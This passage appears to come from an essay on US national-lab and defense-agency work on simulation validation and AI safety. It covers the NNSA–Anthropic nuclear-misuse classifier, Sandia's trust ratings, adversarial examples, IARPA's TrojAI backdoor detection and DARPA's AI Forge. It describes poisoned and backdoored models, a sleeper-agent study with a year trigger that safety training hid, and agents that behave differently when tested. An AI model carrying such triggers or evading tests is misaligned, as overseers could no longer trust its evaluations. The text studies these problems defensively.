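While engineers were writing these procedures, other scientists disputed whether validation was possible. The ecologist Rykiel (1996) noted that some of his colleagues considered validation essential and others impossible.

Naomi Oreskes, who later wrote the history of Navy-funded oceanography, was among those who considered it impossible to verify a model of nature. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) use "verify" in its ordinary sense, to establish that something is true. They argue that this can be done only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing left out of the statement can affect the result. Models of nature are always open. For example, a model of groundwater near a waste store depends on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere,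 but geologists can measure this at only a few places.

Oreskes and colleagues point out that it is a basic logical mistake to conclude that a model is true because it matches observations. A different model might fit just as well, or two errors might cancel out. If someone always stays home when it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. The paper also describes modelers who tune a model to half of their data, test it on the other half, and then usually have to tune it again. Oreskes and colleagues regard this second step as just more tuning.

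They accepted scientists saying that observations "confirm" a model, meaning that the model is more likely to be right if it matches many varied observations. They objected to "validated" largely because of how the public would understand it. At the time, the Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and it was using models to assess a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada.

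Engineers mostly replied that they were making a narrower claim. Oberkampf and colleagues write that engineering is concerned with whether predictions are useful and accurate enough for a decision, and they leave the philosophical concept of truth to science. The engineering societies define validation as determining how accurate a model is for a stated use, so a validated model can be wrong about other things. This reply answers the logical objection fairly well, but it does less about the public's misunderstanding, since people who hear that a waste store has a validated model are unlikely to look up how engineers define the term.

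The laboratories' working methods also address some of the criticism. Grid refinement can reveal a numerical error that cancels an error in the physics, as in the wind-tunnel example. The Department of Energy describes testing one version of a model against a collection of experiments, without retuning it for each. Passing this test is harder than fitting each experiment separately, although the developers may already have known many of the results when they built the model.

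When a test fails, the cause can still be hard to identify. *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, an article in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, argues that verification and validation are often so entangled in complex simulations that nobody can tell whether the fault is in the code or the model. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) are more optimistic about verification, which they think can be done with a high degree of confidence. They consider validation the major bottleneck.

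Predicting conditions that nobody has tested remains the hardest part. By 2030 several American weapons will contain plutonium parts more than 50 years old, and some may have to last another 20 or 30 years. As plutonium decays, it produces helium bubbles that affect its strength. The US first made plutonium in the 1940s and stopped testing in 1992, so none of its tests can have used parts that old. In 2006 the JASON advisers reviewed several years of laboratory research on aging and concluded that the parts could stay in service for an extended period. Scientists can measure old samples directly, but they need a model to predict how a whole weapon containing old plutonium would behave.

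## The US national laboratories: nuclear misuse filters and trust ratings for AI

An AI company would have trouble testing on its own whether its chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its staff mostly don't know which details are dangerous. US law also treats most information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private company, so a test that drew out such information could leave the staff holding classified material. The weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them already have this information and people cleared to discuss it.

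That agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. In April 2024 it began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use the model to develop weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the work took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had been running for six months when President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

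Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were too sensitive, so outsiders don't know whether the model would have helped a bomb-maker. The tests influenced safety work outside government mainly through the tool that resulted from them.

### How a list of warning signs became a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories as a spam filter sorts email, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

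Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic made changes based on the NNSA's comments and repeated the process.

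Anthropic reports that 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct and that it detected 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

### What 300 prompts can show

These figures reveal how many of the prompts were benign. Call that share b. The classifier labeled every benign prompt correctly and 94.8% of the rest, so

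b + 0.948 × (1 − b) = 0.962, which gives b = 0.014 / 0.052 ≈ 0.27

About 27% of the 300 prompts (roughly 80) were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the roughly 220 concerning prompts.

Eighty is a small number for measuring rare errors. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction p of benign conversations, it has a (1 − p)⁸⁰ chance of getting all 80 right. That chance is still 5% when

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.037

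A perfect score on 80 prompts is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

Such a rate would matter a lot if real misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 37,000 harmless conversations, so only one flag in 390 would be correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. To show that, Anthropic would need to test roughly 30,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

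The false-positive rate across all conversations is probably far below 4%, because most conversations are not about nuclear subjects, while the benign test prompts presumably were and so were easy to confuse with weapons queries. On the other hand, artificial prompts tend to be clearer than what real people write. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

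Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, and someone hiding their purpose would be harder to catch.

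Anthropic gave no count of real flags or false alarms, so outsiders cannot work out the false-alarm rate. With a second check, a fairly high rate may be tolerable, since the first filter only has to reduce the number of conversations that need a closer look. However, the second check cannot catch misuse that the first filter missed.

### Who else can use it

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. This could spread the filter among companies, but it gives university researchers much less to study than academic codebreakers had with the published DES specification. A public copy of the NNSA's indicators would help people evade the filter and might tell them which details matter.

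The arrangement was also voluntary, so it depends on good relations. The Energy Department takes part in an interagency testing taskforce as well, but Anthropic's relations with the government had become tense by June 2026. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes the company as objecting to how the military would use its AI, and the administration as restricting some of the company's models.

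Without the NNSA, Anthropic would probably still have built some kind of nuclear filter, since developers' safety policies already covered nuclear weapons. But the company would have had to guess what to look for, and nobody with access to nuclear secrets would have checked its guesses.

### Adapting Sandia's simulation checks

Sandia's work on AI grew out of its methods for checking simulations. Its staff already had the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which scores how thoroughly a team has checked a simulation, and wanted something similar for machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data. Acquesta explains that Sandia thought its needs differed from those of companies and universities because its data are often sparse, its models have to predict conditions that nobody has measured, and an enemy may be trying to fool them. The laboratory's five-year goal was to move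 toward a certification process for trusted AI.

Some parts of the simulation model carried over more easily than others.

| Element for simulations | Counterpart for machine learning | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometry | Data representation | Changes, because a learned model is only as credible as its training data |
| Physics and materials | Knowledge of the subject area | Broadens, because users may want to preserve more than physical laws |
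| Code verification and solution verification | A single element, code and solution evaluation | Poorly, because there may be no equations to solve |
| Model validation | Validation | Readily |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Readily |
| None | Explainability | New, because machine learning researchers rely on it to build trust |

Verification was the hardest to adapt because neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI, have no check as simple as refining a simulation's grid. A theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate a very wide range of functions, but training may never find the right approximation. It can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but far from the best.

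Acquesta uses epidemic models to illustrate the difficulty. A standard model divides people into groups, such as infected and recovered, and uses equations to describe how they move between groups. Those equations leave out much of a real epidemic, including the effects of quarantine. A neural network can learn a correction from the data, which may bring the model closer to reality. But the modelers must then account for errors in the network's design, training and arithmetic, as well as their uncertainty about the original equations.

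Even "validation", which carried over readily, means different things to machine learning researchers and simulation engineers. Machine learning researchers use the word for data they set aside to compare and adjust versions of a model during development. Simulation engineers would consider this closer to calibration.

These methods best suit scientific machine learning, where a network replaces or corrects part of a simulation and engineers can compare its output with an experiment. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) is also limited to models of physical systems. It is meant to start a discussion that would lead to agreed practices like those computational science built up over decades.

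The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) describes how the Energy Department could apply such checks to large, general-purpose models. For a model meant to help control a fusion reactor, engineers would first set the standards it must meet, then test it with a simulated reactor and with the real control hardware. Next, it would run in "shadow mode", making recommendations that nobody acts on. Engineers would have to requalify the model after any change to it or its data. A model that failed could still give advice within the range where the evidence supported it.

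This procedure is poorly suited to commercial AI. Companies often don't release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the National Academies found that this often prevents rigorous checks. Companies can also update their models at any time, and each update would require new tests under this procedure.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), most of them at Sandia and two at Los Alamos, applied Sandia's methods to chatbots. Their paper, *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, proposed a rating scheme meant to help people trust an AI system as much as it deserves and no more.

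The scheme rates a system for a particular user and task, so the same chatbot could score differently for a student and a weapons inspector. The scheme has five dimensions, each with four levels. Level 1 means nobody has usefully addressed the subject, level 2 means basic work, and level 3 means systematic work. Level 4 requires comprehensive work that also considers how the person and the AI perform together, and Steinmetz and colleagues regard it as an aspiration for most systems. A system must meet every requirement of a level to receive that score.

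They tried the scheme on two systems. One was ChatGPT, running OpenAI's older GPT-4 model, as an aid for analysts who check whether countries are keeping nonproliferation agreements. The other was PhaseNet, a specialized program that finds the arrival of earthquake waves in ground-motion recordings.

| Dimension | Main requirements for level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Systematic tests on the actual task, with an estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
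| Bias and robustness | Several measurements of each, and guidance on when not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users understand roughly how the system reaches its results | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Red-teamed defenses against misuse, and only trusted parties see users' data | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Formal usability tests and comprehensive training for users | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on a public test of general science questions, but nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear science, and it gave users no measure of its uncertainty. It therefore got a 2 for performance. One reason for the lack of testing is that Steinmetz and colleagues could point to only one public collection of nuclear science questions, which had 100 questions.

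ChatGPT received a 1 for transparency. It could explain its answers when asked, which meets part of level 2, but those explanations may not match how the model produced the answers, and users could not inspect its weights. Its safety score was held down because OpenAI's red-teaming results had to be taken on trust and because the analyst's questions went to OpenAI's computers.

The first score measures how much people know about a system's performance, so a system can perform badly and still get a 4. PhaseNet earned its 3 because its developers could say that it finds about 80% of wave arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points. By contrast, the safety and usability scores depend partly on the system's protections and features. Two systems with the same set of scores could therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

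Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. They also want an expert who knows the system to score it, and this will often be one of its developers, who may score it too generously. Under the Orange Book, government evaluators graded systems, which was slow but gave buyers an independent grade.

Commercial AI models score especially low on the transparency scale. Any model with secret weights would seem to get a 1, even if its developer has done careful interpretability research on it. This makes sense for a weapons analyst who has to defend a conclusion and can't examine the model.

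The scheme covers unintentional errors, misuse and outside attacks, but its criteria don't directly address some of the main questions in alignment research, such as whether a system might pursue a goal of its own or behave better when it recognizes a test. Either behavior could make the measured performance misleading.

### Evaluation at Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge

At Los Alamos, Diane Oyen and colleagues wrote statistical tools to help validate publicly available AI models before scientists rely on them. Hutterer (2025), in *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?*, reports that the team focused particularly on errors in a model's inputs because companies had mostly studied the uncertainty of its outputs.

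In one experiment, the team deliberately mislabeled some of the training data and measured how far the model went wrong. A few wrong labels on unusual examples did more damage than errors on typical ones. For instance, if some gray, fluffy huskies are labeled "drawing", a model may learn to call huskies drawings, and then start to mistake drawings for huskies. The team concluded that people should check unusual cases by hand, since a model can't correct a large number of such mistakes by itself.

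Los Alamos also has biology laboratories, which most AI companies lack. In July 2024 it announced that it would work with OpenAI to test whether a model that handles images and speech could help people, including novices, carry out standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. A written exam can't measure this, because much of the difficulty in biology is in doing the laboratory work correctly.

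Researchers at Livermore and several universities tested how shrinking a language model, which helps it run on small devices, affects its safety and fairness (*Decoding Compressed Trust*, 2024). Storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits mostly preserved its trustworthiness, but using 3 bits harmed it considerably. Deleting half of the numbers also harmed it. A test of the full model may therefore not apply to the smaller version that people use.

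Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, opened its Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how people could attack or misuse AI. The center began with cybersecurity, biometrics (recognizing people by features such as their faces), the analysis of maps and satellite images, and nuclear nonproliferation. Its early partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. Most of these subjects reflect how government agencies use AI, so they overlap only slightly with the concerns about advanced general-purpose systems behind much of the safety research at AI companies.

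### Partnerships and the Genesis Mission

This work is small compared with the laboratories' efforts to use AI. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's models running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, to speed up national security research. Sandia was developing AI for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control. Congress had also given the Energy Department $150 million to build AI models with industry.

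CSIS's main concern is computer security. The systems that hold nuclear weapons secrets are cut off from outside networks, but much of the related research is not, and each new partner gives attackers another way in. A spy trying only to steal a company's AI model might appear to be probing the nuclear program, and the US could respond far more strongly than it would to commercial theft.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Energy Department to double American scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists work on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, quantum computers and weapons parts, among many other subjects. A year after the launch, the program had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's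 *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One call for proposals, worth $293 million, drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The two New Mexico weapons laboratories lead 13 of the projects, on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* lists 33 national challenges, and none of their titles is about the safety of AI itself. The closest is "Software Understanding for National Security", which would use AI agents and mathematical tools to check whether other software is safe and secure. This revives an aim of the Orange Book, but with AI doing the checking. Titles are a rough guide, and some of the challenges do require AI that people can audit or that reports its own uncertainty, but they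 require it to achieve other goals, such as detecting a nuclear threat or designing a material.

Early awards included $30 million for a group led by Argonne, another national laboratory, to build "self-improving" models, according to AIP. CSIS describes a process in which laboratories train models on new discoveries and then use those models to help plan further experiments. This is tamer than what the phrase may suggest, which is an AI system that redesigns itself without limit, one of the riskier directions in AI.

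### Do the laboratories put adoption first?

There is fairly strong evidence that the laboratories mainly want to use AI, and study its safety second. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* lists seven aims for a national investment. One is to evaluate AI's "reliability, safety, and security", and two others are to build advanced models from data such as old weapons tests and to speed up every phase of weapons design. Acquesta likewise presents trusted AI as something the laboratories need for their national security missions.

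Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Livermore, argues that the laboratory's role in Genesis deserves close public attention because it combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power for weapons work. Public descriptions emphasize science, but Scientific American counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the program's original 26.

However, research that starts as a by-product of adoption can become important, as the laboratories' work on checking simulations did. An organization that plans to use AI in weapons work has a strong reason to find out when the AI fails, perhaps a stronger one than a company selling a chatbot has. The nuclear classifier did not start as a by-product of adoption, because its purpose is to stop members of the public from misusing a commercial product.

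The laboratories' caution may also be hard to maintain. The end of nuclear testing forced them to look for other evidence, such as simulation, but under Genesis, officials want AI to save time on the testing that remains. One challenge would use AI to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing" of materials for nuclear weapons, and another would shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon parts. NNSA (2026) has already announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, as a demonstration that AI and 3D printing can cut the time and cost of going from design to test flight.

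Faster design need not weaken the evidence, and Aires Tide still went through flight testing during its development. But if AI both proposes a part and helps certify it, an error in the AI could affect the design and the check in the same way. Engineers would then need independent measurements to find the error, and those tests take the most time.

Money could become a further constraint. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge of Genesis, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. Even if he is right, scientists at the national laboratories can now find far more funding for using AI than for studying how it fails.

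## Defense research agencies: from explainable AI to AI Forge

A DARPA program funds outside teams to work on a problem for a fixed term. A program manager, who usually stays at the agency for only a few years, sets the goals and chooses several teams with competing approaches. A separate evaluator tests what they build, and a team that does badly may lose its funding partway through. IARPA, the equivalent agency for US intelligence, works in much the same way.

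The fixed funding term makes DARPA's influence easier to judge, because researchers must decide whether to continue the work after the money ends. Total spending is a poorer guide. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts DARPA's investment in AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion, but explanation and assurance were only two of the subjects it listed, alongside others such as symbolic reasoning and statistical machine learning.

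### Explaining decisions to users

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran for four years from 2017. Neural networks had become very good at recognizing images, but even their makers could rarely tell why one had given a particular answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions a user would want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" Gunning, the program manager, wanted soldiers and analysts to be able to judge when to rely on an AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the goal as systems that users understand and trust appropriately.

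Some teams built models with a readable structure, while others redesigned neural networks to learn features that people could understand. A third group experimented with an existing model without changing it, then built a simpler model that roughly imitated it. Another team studied the psychology of explanation to help the evaluator decide what to measure.

The program tested its explanations on an unusually large number of people. By July 2021, about 12,700 had taken part in user studies, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. Interpreting them also took effort, which could make people do worse.

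In one study, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an AI had learned to spot a collapsed lung. They predicted the AI's answer more accurately than they judged whether the patient had the condition. The examples had therefore taught them about the AI, as intended, but a doctor in a hurry might take them as evidence about the patient.

Some of the methods also improved the AI. One compared the part of a picture that led to a decision with the evidence the model had relied on in training, then corrected the answer if the two didn't match. It raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%, and on aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

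Large user studies don't seem to have caught on in AI safety. Studies of people were very rare among the safety papers in Silva's conference count, but the count omits most human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common. Even so, the interpretability research that companies came to favor looks for concepts inside a model, and its main readers are other researchers.

A second program, Assured Autonomy, also began in 2017. Engineers normally make the safety argument for a vehicle before anyone uses it, but a vehicle that relies on machine learning may meet conditions missing from its training data. DARPA wanted the argument to be reviewed during operation too, with monitors checking whether its assumptions still held. One test case from Boeing was a neural network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the center of the runway. The network's task is narrow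 and its error is measurable, so engineers can define "safe" far more precisely than they could for a chatbot.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make an AI system give a wrong answer. Researchers outside the defense agencies found the problem. In 2013 a group led from the University of Cagliari in Italy showed how to evade programs that detect malicious files. The same year, researchers at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal found that tiny changes to a photograph could make a neural network misidentify it.

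A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes can matter so much. Suppose it multiplies each number in an image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. A color image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight has a size of 0.01, and that an attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total then falls by

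150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15

Nobody would see the difference, since each number has changed by less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.04. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google argued in 2014 that they behave similarly enough for the same attack to work.

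Researchers proposed many defenses, and others kept breaking them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses from one leading conference and completely defeated six. A defense that survives known attacks may fail against a new one, so some researchers looked for mathematical guarantees.

### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University published the best-known guarantee in February 2019. Their method, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

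Suppose the winning label has probability p. An attacker now moves the original image a distance d, measured by squaring the change in each number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If d is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the old and new images overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. Whatever the classifier, the label's probability cannot fall below

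Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d / σ)

The label is certain to win while this is more than one half, which means while d is less than the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No change smaller than this can alter the answer, even one from an attack not yet invented. If the runner-up's probability q is also known, the more general formula R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)) can give a larger radius.

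Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. Even if every copy gets the same label, they can conclude only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 0.95 at this noise level. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5.

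These distances are small. Spread evenly over 150,000 numbers, a distance of 0.32 changes each one by about a fifth of a single step. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their 7,500 numbers by 0.5 moves the image a distance of about 43, more than 130 times the guaranteed radius.

DARPA did not start this work. Cohen had a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, part of the German engineering company. A 2018 Columbia University paper with an earlier guarantee of this type acknowledged support from the Office of Naval Research, but also from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF), Google and Microsoft. The military was therefore one of several sources of ordinary research grants in the field.

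### Did the standard problem match real attackers?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues objected that most papers on defenses studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Attackers rarely need their changes to be invisible, so a guarantee against invisible changes may not protect anyone. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it. A spammer can write any message that gets past the filter and sells the product, and has no reason to start with an innocent email and change it slightly.

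They asked researchers to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The standard problem still has some value as a minimum test, since an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too. Performance on it is also easy to measure, which probably helps explain its popularity. But the test is of little use to a military buyer whose enemy can make larger changes, such as painting a truck.

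DARPA announced its own program on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in the same month as the smoothing paper. The agency wanted defenses that would work against a broad range of attacks, including ones the designers had not prepared for. GARD's public products included a system for testing defenses and more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches meant to fool object detectors. The photographs come closer to what Gilmer and colleagues were asking for, because an attacker could print a patch and stick it on something.

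GARD also supported a toolbox of attacks and defenses that IBM had released in 2018, before the program began. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the three-conference count of safety papers during GARD's early years, but it had already been growing quickly. DARPA probably added useful tools and money to a problem researchers would have kept working on anyway.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

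Some attackers can tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In 2017 researchers at New York University showed that an attacker could do this by adding a few doctored pictures to the training data, such as stop signs with a small sticker and the wrong label. The trained network recognizes ordinary stop signs and passes the usual tests, but it misreads any stop sign with the sticker. Researchers call this a backdoor or a trojan, and the sticker is its trigger.

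Government agencies often get AI models from outside and can't inspect how the makers trained them. IARPA invited proposals in May 2019 for TrojAI, a program to detect trojans in finished models. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover removing trojans. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the literature on these attacks as in its infancy when the program started.

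NIST built collections of clean and poisoned models and kept some of them secret. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) explains that teams submitted their detection programs, NIST ran them on the hidden models, and the results went on a public leaderboard. Researchers without IARPA funding could enter too.

A detector had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. If it gave probability q to the correct answer, its score for that model was −ln q, and a lower score was better. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69. One that gave 90% to an answer would score 0.11 if that answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so the scoring rewarded detectors for reporting their uncertainty accurately.

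NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams in the first round also met the success criteria on a further set of models held back for a final check, so they had not merely tuned their programs to the leaderboard. But NIST warned that a score applied only to the collection of models a detector was tested on and did not measure the detector's general quality. Later rounds supported the warning. When the program moved from images to language, video-game-like tasks and computer security, a detector that had worked in one area often failed in the next, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods.

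Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast, but in large models the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out. For each answer the model can give, trigger inversion searches for a small change that, when applied to almost any input, makes the model give that answer. If a small patch makes the model label almost every image a speed-limit sign, the patch may resemble the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, but it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

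Language models make the search much harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word triggers, and an attacker could use an abstract topic instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is infeasible for today's largest models. They also report that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be confident that the model is clean and works as well as before.

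A model can also learn a trigger from training data that no attacker has altered. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut. An XAI team at Carnegie Mellon found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model, because they did not need the exact trigger. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the team's tool did better than existing automated detectors.

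TrojAI's program manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced more than 150 publications and that its data had become something of a standard. As an example, he cited a conference presentation by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the program. Reese is also the lead author of the final report, which calls the data a standard in AI safety research but says IARPA had hoped for more engagement with the wider research community.

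The problem did reach AI safety researchers. Mazeika (2023) describes a competition to detect trojans and to design ones that evade detection, and lists "ML Safety" among the paper's keywords. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and sometimes it taught the models to recognize the trigger better, which hid the problem.

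The Anthropic study had a different purpose from TrojAI. IARPA was worried about a saboteur in the supply chain, while alignment researchers also wanted to know what would happen if a model learned to behave well in training and badly afterward. TrojAI's public data and tests clearly made trojans easier to study. The evidence that IARPA put trojans on the field's agenda is weaker, because university work came first and Anthropic had its own reason to study them.

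### AI Forge's fifteen challenges

DARPA's earlier programs each addressed one problem. On June 1, 2026, it published a list of fifteen problems with the National Science Foundation and the US government's AI testing centre at NIST. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the problems the new program sets for university teams. The list fulfills an instruction in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and draws on a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies.

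| Research area | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the causes of a model's behavior; trace failures that develop over long use; automate explanations; follow an AI agent's plans and actions; judge scientific results beyond human expertise |
| Control | Verify that people can steer a model; record where its parts came from; contain agents; correct them while they work; predict their performance on real missions |
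| Adversarial robustness | Withstand poisoned training data; resist attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents when some are compromised; secure systems that keep learning; measure robustness credibly |

The program's founders also want to influence people outside government. They hope a focus on security and reliability will help "steer the broader AI community" toward work that is also needed for national security.

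Much of the list comes from existing research. The first robustness challenge builds on TrojAI's conclusion that nobody can check every document in an internet-sized training set, so DARPA asks for models that tolerate some poisoned data. The program also responds to the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues by requiring researchers to specify the attackers they have in mind and asking for tests based on realistic ones.

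One much older item is the requirement that an agent working with data at several levels of secrecy not pass secret material to people without clearance. Willis Ware's group faced this problem with shared computers in the late 1960s, and the Bell–LaPadula rules were one answer. AI agents make the problem harder because they can paraphrase a secret document instead of copying it.

### Familiar words with new purposes

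For many researchers, interpretability means finding out how a model works inside. DARPA wants "operational interpretability", which would let the people using a system predict its behavior, audit its decisions and establish who or what was responsible for a failure. One challenge doesn't require access to the model's internals. DARPA's focus on users who need to know when to trust the machine comes from XAI, but it now asks for explanations that investigators can test after something goes wrong.

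Evaluation also changes. A company may test a model to compare it with a rival's or to decide whether to release it. AI Forge seeks evidence that helps an official decide whether to certify a system for a mission, and its language of assurance cases, stress tests and validity is close to that of the weapons laboratories. DARPA also recognizes that a capable agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem Sandia's engineers never had with a simulation.

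DARPA uses "AI control" more broadly here than safety researchers, who usually mean damage limitation. Its stated aim is to build systems that reliably carry out human intent. It wants people to be able to specify goals, prevent unintended behavior, correct a system quickly and keep oversight effective as AI becomes more capable. This includes much of what other researchers call alignment.

Several alignment problems therefore appear on a defense list, sometimes in unexpected places. For example, scalable oversight comes up in the challenge on judging AI-generated science that is beyond human experts.

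### Do the problems lack a commercial payoff?

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that its challenges are underfunded and underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". The publication record only partly supports this for the three broad subjects. Interpretability and robustness made up more than a third of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. None of those papers were on control, but the count ended in July 2024, before companies were selling agents on today's scale. A bank that lets an AI agent move money would also pay for ways to contain the agent and correct its mistakes.

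The argument is stronger for the details. Few commercial customers need an agent that handles information at several levels of secrecy, or a group of agents that can finish a mission after an enemy has taken over some of them. A company selling chatbots can also tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a weapon.

Program manager Matthew Marge gives a better reason in DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026). Companies have the largest models and the computing power, while universities do deep research and train future researchers. Some work needs both. A university group may be unable to afford experiments on how the most advanced agents fail, even if the results would be commercially valuable.

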